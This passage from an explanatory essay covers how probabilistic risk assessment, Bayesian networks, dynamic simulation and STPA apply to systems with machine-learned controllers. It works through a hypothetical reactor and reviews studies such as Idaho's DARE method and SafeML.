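A drawing shows a shared sensor, but not that two separate valves came from the same faulty production run or that one technician reassembled both incorrectly. Either problem can make the valves fail together. Analysts commonly allow for this with a beta factor, the fraction of a part's failures that also disable its duplicate.

The reactor's trip, with a second sensor and a second valve, has a PFD of about 0.0003 if the duplicates fail independently. With a beta factor of 10%, shared causes contribute 0.1 × 0.0025 for the sensors and 0.1 × 0.005 for the valves. Adding the logic unit's 0.00025 and a small allowance for independent double failures gives about 0.001, the figure used for the improved trip above. Shared causes make up nearly three-quarters of that total, so a third valve of the same model would lower it very little.

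Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, most of them at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that studies how to put digital controls into nuclear plants, extend the beta factor to software in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2024). Their model assumes that a shared software fault disables every component in a group once a common input triggers it. Analysts rate the group's defences in seven areas, including input similarity, testing and staff training. In their scoring table, the share of failures that affect the whole group ranges from 76% with the weakest defences to 0.08% with the strongest. Input similarity carries the most weight, nearly a third of the total.

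Buying software from different suppliers does not guarantee that the programs will fail independently. Shorthill and colleagues mention four mathematics programs, written by different companies in different languages, that all produced the same wrong results in 1990. Their method groups components by shared inputs, requirements and design. For learned components, shared training data would be an obvious addition, since a gap in the data can affect two very different networks.

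The gap may even extend to equipment with no learned component. An ingredient that is new to the controller may also be new to the chemists who chose the trip's inhibitor. If the inhibitor fails to stop 2% of the unfamiliar batches that overheat, the reactor with separate sensors has about 0.1 × (0.001 + 0.02) = 0.0021 bursts a year. That is 21 times the limit, although the trip's parts are as reliable as before. This dependence is easy to overlook because the controller and the inhibitor share no components.

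### Uncertainty in the inputs

The controller's failure rate of 0.1 a year is uncertain. The engineers might treat it as their middle estimate, with a 5% chance that the true rate is above 1 a year and a 5% chance that it is below 0.01 a year. Because the trip's parts are familiar, its corresponding range might be only a factor of three either side of 0.001.

To carry these ranges through the calculation, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A program draws a controller rate and a trip PFD at random from their distributions, multiplies them, and repeats this many thousands of times. If the logarithms of both quantities follow normal curves, the results for the reactor with separate sensors are:

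- a middle value of 1 burst in 10,000 years
- a 5% chance that the true frequency is above 13 in 10,000 years
- an average of 3.3 in 10,000 years

The average is much higher than the median because a few very bad controllers raise it. A company that compares the median with its limit will find the reactor just acceptable. But the average, which is more than three times the limit, is the relevant figure for a person who works beside the vessel, because it is the expected frequency of a burst given everything the engineers know.

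Most of the spread comes from the controller. If the engineers knew the trip's PFD exactly, the upper value would drop only from 13 to 10. If the same optimistic engineer supplied both estimates, they may well be wrong in the same direction, and in the extreme case this dependence raises the upper value to 30. The simulation also assumes a shape for each distribution. Engineers can check the shape against records for valves, but for a new learned controller it is an opinion.

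### Idaho's reliability analysis

Shorthill and colleagues also tried to quantify the reliability of a learned component. They tested a neural network that estimates the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel in a simulation of the sodium-cooled Experimental Breeder Reactor II. Operators generally cannot measure this temperature because the fuel bundle leaves little room for sensors. The network infers it from the total coolant flow and the temperature above the core, and a control system called NAMAC uses the estimate to guide operators when one of the two coolant pumps slows down. The team counted any estimate more than 10 °C off as a failure, whatever the cause.

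The method, DARE, assigns each estimate a success probability:

*r* = *Q* × *μ*

*Q* is the network's performance on its training data, which the team set to 1 for the demonstration. *μ* is the average closeness of the current case to nearby training cases (three in this test). Closeness is 1 for an identical case and falls towards 0 with distance. If *r* is below 0.5, the control system rejects the estimate and can use another method.

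DARE was tested on 255 simulated accidents that resembled the training data, each with 2,000 time steps. The network was wrong at about 80,000 of the 510,000 steps, or 16%. DARE rejected all of the wrong estimates and 46,227 of the correct ones, or about 11%. On colder accidents it again rejected all of the wrong estimates, but also 46% of the correct ones. It also caught the errors that arose when a temperature sensor was made to drift by 0.1 °C a second.

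These are good results for a filter, but an analyst could not put *r* into a fault tree as a probability, because it depends on how quickly closeness falls with distance, which the user chooses. For a case that differs from its neighbours by 2.5 °C in one measurement and not at all in the others, the tighter of the team's two settings gives *r* = 0.20 and the looser one 0.67, although the network and its error are the same. When the team instead optimised the distances on the training data, about 500 wrong estimates passed the filter in the new accidents.

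The count of zero wrong estimates amounts to evidence from 255 accidents rather than half a million trials, because successive time steps are a tenth of a second apart and nearly identical. By the 3/*n* rule, the upper bound on the chance of accepting a wrong estimate at some point during an accident is about 1.2%, for accidents like those simulated.

Shorthill and colleagues tried to convert *r* into a conventional reliability figure. Their first formula made the network less reliable with every use, which they rejected because software does not wear out. The second averages *r*, so a network whose cases have an average closeness of 0.95 is rated 95% reliable. Taken literally, this means a wrong estimate every two seconds at ten estimates a second. They acknowledge that the formula may be incomplete, and they do not calculate the plant's accident frequency. To do that, an analyst would need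 the probability, per accident, of accepting a wrong estimate and the probability that operators who relied on it would damage the fuel.

### Simulating the plant and controller together

An ordinary event tree gives each branch a single probability, whatever the state of the plant at that moment. But the reactor's trip prevents a burst only if the mixture is warming at less than about 19 °C a minute as it passes 100 °C.

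If a coolant valve jams once in 100 years, at a random point in a batch, the event tree gives a burst frequency of 0.01 × 0.001 per year, or one burst in 100,000 years. But the learned controller runs the reactor hot from the start, so a jam in the first half of a batch may leave enough unreacted ingredients for the mixture to react too fast for the inhibitor to stop it. If every jam in the first half causes a burst, the vessel bursts once in 200 years, which is 500 times the event tree's estimate.

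Dynamic PRA deals with this by simulating the plant, the controller and the safety equipment together. In one common form, the simulation starts with a single batch. Whenever an event has two possible outcomes, such as a valve opening or jamming, the program splits the batch into two copies and assigns each its probability. It follows every copy to the end and adds up the probabilities of those in which the vessel bursts.

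This suits a frozen controller well because the real network runs inside the simulation, so the analyst does not have to guess how it would respond to a jammed valve. The only sources of randomness are the hardware and the outside conditions. The accuracy of the result is still limited by the accuracy of the simulator.

The number of copies also grows quickly. Ten branching points with two outcomes each produce 1,024 histories, and twenty produce about a million. Analysts usually stop following a copy when its probability becomes negligible. This is risky with a learned controller, because they are looking for odd responses to unlikely combinations of readings. For a controller that learns online, each history would also have to include the months of batches that shaped its parameters.

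### Bayesian networks

Fault trees handle events that either happen or don't, and they are awkward to revise when new evidence arrives during operation. A Bayesian network is more flexible. Each node is an uncertain quantity, arrows run from influences to effects, and each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that influence it. A fault tree is the special case in which every gate's table contains only zeros and ones.

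The reactor's network could have three nodes. "Unfamiliar batch" influences both "monitor raises a flag" and "controller fails". Unfamiliar batches make up 2% of production, as before, and the controller fails in one in 100 of them and in one in 100,000 of the rest. Let the monitor flag 90% of unfamiliar batches and 5% of familiar ones. Before a batch starts, its failure probability is about 2.1 in 10,000. Once the monitor raises a flag, there is a 27% chance that the batch is unfamiliar:

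0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.27

The failure probability rises to 27 in 10,000 for a flagged batch and falls to 0.3 in 10,000 for an unflagged one. If the plant hands flagged batches to its old controller, and that controller runs all of them without failure, failures drop from one in ten years to about one in 68 years. But the plant then runs 33 or 34 batches a year more slowly, most of them unnecessarily.

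For Jackson and colleagues, the two main advantages of Bayesian networks are that they make dependencies explicit and that analysts can update them as evidence comes in. The drawbacks are the computing effort and the number of probabilities required. A node with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024, which experts find hard to estimate well. In the reactor's network, the crucial probability is the 90%, which describes how a monitor performs on batches that, by definition, nobody had data for.

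### SafeML in a vehicle platoon

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar network for a simulated platoon, a line of self-driving vehicles that closely follow a human-driven one. A neural network trained on images from a German collection of more than 50,000 traffic signs reads speed-limit signs.

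A monitor called SafeML checks each reading by comparing the new image with training images of the sign that the neural network reported. It measures the difference with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the amount by which one set of pixel values would have to shift to match the other. It then estimates, by random resampling, the probability that a difference that large would arise by chance. If that probability is 1% or less for any of the three colour channels, SafeML flags the reading as unreliable.

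The Bayesian network combines the flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. It produces probabilities for six states, three of which appear here.

| Situation | Fully safe | Elevated risk | Critical machine-learning failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit as read, no flag | 42.5% | 15.1% | 4.1% |
| Above the limit as read, no flag | 10.2% | 31.8% | 4.0% |
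| Within the limit as read, flag | 2.4% | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| Above the limit as read, flag | 3.0% | 17.6% | 42.5% |

Without SafeML, a misread sign could put a speeding vehicle in the first row, where "fully safe" is the most likely state. When SafeML flags a reading, the failure state becomes the most likely one, and the vehicle falls back on ordinary adaptive cruise control. Arshadizadeh and colleagues list ten cases with SafeML in use. It flagged eight of them, including six misread signs and two correct readings.

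The design is sensible, particularly because it models a failure of the learned component separately, but the evidence for it is thin. The team acknowledges that SafeML sometimes misses misread signs, but the study concentrated on images that the neural network had misread, so the results do not show how often this would happen in ordinary traffic. Comparing a single image with the pixels of a whole class may also cause many false alarms, since one image naturally has a narrower range of brightness. The flag is either yes or no, so a slightly dark image and an almost black one can have the same effect.

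The percentages are hard to interpret because Arshadizadeh and colleagues do not explain where the probabilities in the network's tables came from. The 54% is also the probability of the failure state, not of a crash. To estimate the risk of a crash, an analyst would still need the number of signs misread per hour, the share of those misreadings that SafeML catches, and the chance that an uncaught misreading leads to a collision.

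### Likelihood bands

Analysts can use ranges when they have little basis for a precise figure. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) does this for general-purpose AI systems, whose possible harms reach far beyond a single plant. Assessors place each scenario in one of nine likelihood levels. The highest, LL-8, covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10 within the assessment period, and the lowest, LL-0, covers anything less likely than one in a trillion. Each likelihood applies to an outcome of a stated severity, on a six-level scale.

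Assessors do not have to guess the likelihood of a whole scenario at once. They break it into steps and estimate each on the condition that the previous one has happened, for example:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

They also record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. When team members disagree, they compare their reasoning and use the highest estimate that is still defensible after the discussion. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that bands avoid the false precision of exact probabilities for events without precedent. Their spreadsheet tool was still in early testing.

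The stepwise estimates and the written assumptions would carry over to the reactor without much change. It makes sense to reserve the bands for quantities that nobody has measured, because multiplying bands multiplies their widths. If the engineers put the controller between one failure in 10 years and one in 100 years, and keep the measured PFD of 0.001 for the trip, the vessel bursts between once in 10,000 years and once in 100,000 years. The whole range meets the limit. If they also put the trip in a band, from 0.001 to 0.01, the range extends up to one burst in 1,000 years and no longer shows whether the vessel meets the limit.

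The tool reports the highest risk level among the scenarios in a category, so that milder scenarios do not dilute it. This feature should not carry over to the reactor, where the relevant figure is the total risk from all initiating events, as it was for Chambers's fuel tank.

Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing modern AI to modelling a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself. The comparison is fair for a controller that learns online, though poor for a frozen reactor controller. If the controller learns online, a band wide enough to cover next year's parameters may be too wide to be useful.

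### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, has a more basic objection to fault trees. As Diemert and Weber present her view, safety is a problem of control rather than of component reliability, and accidents happen because nothing enforced a necessary limit on the system's behaviour. This is what happens when the batch warms too fast for the inhibitor even though every part of the trip works, and a tree built from component failures does not include that accident.

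Leveson's alternative, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), has four steps. For the reactor they would go as follows:

1. The analysts name the losses and the hazards that lead to them, here a death and a runaway reaction.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what, and which measurements come back. It includes the operators and the engineers who retrain the network.
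3. They take each command in turn and ask whether it could be dangerous if the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it too early or too late, or continues it for too long or too short a time. "The controller increases the coolant flow after the reaction has outrun the jacket" is an unsafe control action of the third sort.
4. They work out how each unsafe action could come about, including through wrong beliefs, conflicting goals and delays.

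Diemert and Weber adapted this to systems that change themselves. They added a step that sorts each adaptation into one of their four types, from Type 0 to Type III. They also added a standard diagram of the part that adapts. That part monitors the system, analyses its condition, plans a change and carries it out, using a shared store of knowledge.

They tried it on three systems:

| System | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios | Countermeasures |
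|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Wireless sensor network | 2 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
| Unmanned underwater vehicle | 3 | 45 | 60 | 50 |

The water heater chooses from a fixed set of controller gains, each of which is safe only in certain conditions. One unsafe action occurs when the monitoring part updates the inflow value late. The heater then picks gains for conditions that no longer hold, and the water overheats. The reactor could fail the same way if it kept a gain meant for cold cooling water after the water had warmed up. In the sensor network, which reports security incidents, conflicting goals can leave the planning part unable to choose any configuration, so it does nothing. Some sensors then stay cut off, and the guards never hear of an incident. The underwater vehicle may rely on an inaccurate model of how speed affects its sensors and go too fast to measure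 properly.

Nobody would have found these scenarios by listing component failures such as stuck valves. Diemert and Weber concede that they have not tested whether their version finds more than ordinary STPA, or whether two teams would get the same results. There are far too many possible scenarios to write down, so they generally worked out only one or two for each unsafe action.

### The reply from risk analysis

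A risk analyst can answer that PRA doesn't require a broken part. Kaplan and Garrick defined a scenario as anything that can go wrong. Once someone notices that the inhibitor may act too late, the analyst adds a branch to the event tree. If 1% of overheated batches warm too fast, the vessel bursts 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year from this cause alone, ten times the limit. Leveson's objection then applies to the habit of listing only component failures, not to the arithmetic.

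This is a good reply, but it assumes that somebody has already noticed the problem, and STPA helps people notice it. The 1% can also change with the next retraining or a new production target, unlike a valve's failure rate.

The analyst's stronger argument is that numbers help set priorities. The water heater's 15 countermeasures are not ranked by importance. With only an STPA, the reactor company would know that a shared sensor and a late response to an unfamiliar batch are both dangerous, but not that the sensor contributes ten times as much to the risk, or that a tenfold better controller would reduce the total risk by only 8%.

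### Putting unsafe actions into a fault tree

The Idaho framework combines system-theoretic analysis with fault trees. Its first tool uses the analysis to find unsafe actions, with particular attention to faults that could defeat duplicate equipment. These actions become events in a fault tree alongside the hardware failures. Two other tools estimate probabilities for the software. One is for early designs without test data and uses the mistakes that people tend to make during development. The other uses the defects that testers find.

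The second tool requires data on how often each kind of defect leads to each kind of unsafe action. To collect this data, researchers read about 1,000 defect reports, spending five to ten minutes on each. They found that 52% of timing defects led to actions that came too early, too late or in the wrong order. Among algorithm defects, 53% led to a harmful action and 22% to a missing one. The estimates for some of the rarer combinations are very rough, with uncertainties of up to 291%. Shorthill and colleagues have since tried to automate the classification with a language-processing program, partly to get enough data to reduce these uncertainties.

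Both tools depend on the software being written by people, whose mistakes leave traces in code, reviews and test reports. There are no defect reports for a neural network's weights, so for a learned controller, analysts could keep the first half of the method and replace the second. They would simulate the reactor with the real network in the loop and count how often each unsafe action occurs per batch. "Too little coolant, too late" would become an event in the fault tree, with a probability from the simulation instead of from defect records.

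Other researchers have used fault trees and models of how an adaptive system moves between configurations to calculate the probability that it ends up in a hazardous one. Diemert and Weber object that such analyses assume the adapting part carries out every change correctly. An analyst can drop that assumption by adding events such as "the new gain arrives a minute late", but must also assign each one a probability.

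After retraining the controller, the company can usually keep its list of unsafe actions, because the controller still operates one valve and can misuse it in the same ways. But the company has to estimate the probability of each action again for every version.
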